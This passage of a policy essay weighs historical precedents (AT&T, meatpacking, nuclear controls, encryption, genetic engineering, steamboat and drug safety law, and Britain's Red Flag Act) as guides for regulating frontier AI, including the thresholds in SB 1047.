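Several leading AI developers have asked for regulation, but large firms have done so before, and these requests may not mean that AI developers would resist regulation less than Google or Microsoft did. In the early twentieth century, AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, accepted regulation in exchange for running a single national telephone system. Mark Zuckerberg called for new privacy rules in March 2019, four months before Facebook agreed to its $5 billion penalty. Meta then spent years fighting European privacy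 decisions.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026), a law student's article in the *Washington University Law Review*, describes an older case. The largest American meatpackers opposed federal inspection until Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* destroyed public trust in their products. They then supported the 1906 inspection law, as long as taxpayers paid for the inspectors.

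AI developers are unusual in warning that their own products could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and said it would slow the development of new capabilities when its safeguards needed time to catch up. OpenAI may well be sincere, but the meatpackers' example is a reason to look at which rules a developer supports and who would pay for them. The dispute over an antitrust waiver raises the same question.

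National security concerns could weaken enforcement more against AI developers than against the firms in these cases. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. A government that wants to keep this lead has a reason to enforce the law less strictly against its own developers. The first AT&T case is a precedent, because the Defense Department lobbied against separating Western Electric from AT&T.

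How much a rule would shorten the lead depends on its design. A one-month delay to each new model would use up about a seventh of the average lead, while a year-long approval process would use up all of it. Rules against theft are easier to reconcile with national security, since a rival that stole the best model could close the gap immediately. The evidence on security standards is therefore likely to remain useful even to a government that dislikes most regulation.

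### Would nuclear or genetic research be a better model?

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study (Vermeer, 2024), compares AI with four other technologies. It concludes that none is a perfect match and that the best model for governing AI depends on how AI develops.

| Technology | What happened | When it would suit AI, according to Vermeer |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Treaties and controls on nuclear material helped limit the number of states that have acquired weapons to ten. President Kennedy had feared 15 to 25 by the 1970s | AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can track |
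| Internet | The US government paid for early research, then left the standards to private bodies | AI poses little risk |
| Encryption | The United States restricted exports of strong encryption until the late 1990s. Determined users got it anyway, and weakened versions left security flaws that were still turning up in 2023 | Mostly a warning against trying to control the spread of software |
| Genetic engineering | Scientists paused some experiments in the 1970s until they had agreed on safety rules. Later guidelines did not stop a Chinese scientist from creating gene-edited babies | AI is dangerous but cheap enough for many people to build |

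The nuclear precedent fits better than technology regulation if the aim is to control who can train the most powerful AI models. Training them takes large numbers of specialised chips, which governments can count, and an international agreement could reach developers that no American or European regulator can. The precedent fits much less well once a model exists, because a finished model is a file that can be copied. Vermeer notes that when a country failed to protect its nuclear secrets, it could not undo the loss. Open models lag only a short time behind the most advanced ones, which suggests that controls on chips would provide only temporary safety.

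The genetic-engineering model fits a narrow danger that researchers already agree on. The pause of the 1970s worked because a fairly small group of scientists shared a concern about specific experiments. In 2023 an open letter asked AI developers for a general pause, and even many of its signatories ignored it. Vermeer thought that a frightening incident might change this. After the July attack OpenAI delayed some of its own training, but no industry-wide pause had followed by December. Developers might agree more easily to a narrower pause, such as not testing hacking agents with reduced safeguards until the test environment has passed an outside inspection.

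The internet model is hard to defend for agents that can break into other companies' computer systems. It may still suit low-risk technical matters, such as a common format for moving chat histories between services.

### Steamboats, medicines and the red flag

Industrial safety law is a closer precedent than antitrust or privacy law for machines that can kill bystanders. Lindsey uses the history of industrial safety law to criticise California's vetoed SB 1047, but much of that history also applies to later bills.

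American steamboats often exploded in the early nineteenth century. In 1838 Congress required inspections but did not define what was safe, and left local judges to appoint the inspectors. The law barred anyone with a financial interest in building steamboats from serving as an inspector, and it was hard to find other people who understood boilers. In 1852 Congress added detailed standards, including a pressure test for boilers, but enforcement remained local and sometimes corrupt. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which was overloaded and had a badly repaired boiler, exploded, probably killing more than 1,700 people. Congress created a national inspection service in 1871, 33 years after the first law.

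Lindsey is too generous in thinking that steamboats needed no major safety reform after that. In 1904 about a thousand people died when the *General Slocum* burned in New York, weeks after a federal inspector approved its rotten life jackets. A central regulator is probably necessary, but it can make the same mistakes as a private auditor. AI inspectors would also start at a disadvantage because they have no equivalent of the boiler test.

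Drug regulation is a better precedent for deciding when to release a model. The 1906 drug law mainly required truthful labels, and regulators had to show that a product was dangerous before they could remove it, much as the FTC would have to do with an AI model today. Since 1938, manufacturers have had to show that a new drug is safe before selling it. This puts the burden of proof on the party that knows most about the product, but it requires tests that both sides trust. A rule that applies only before sale also would not have covered a model that OpenAI used only internally.

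Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 shows the opposite risk. It limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament had in mind steam engines weighing up to 14 tons, but the same rules applied to one-ton cars until 1896. Lindsey does not try to prove the common claim that the Act caused Britain's slow start in making cars.

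SB 1047, by contrast, would have covered less over time. It applied only to models that both took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Analysts expected the cost of that much computing to fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, so the law would have exempted increasingly powerful models. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but not the cost threshold. Parliament took 31 years to repeal the red flag rule, so a law on AI should let the regulator raise or lower every threshold without waiting for the legislature.
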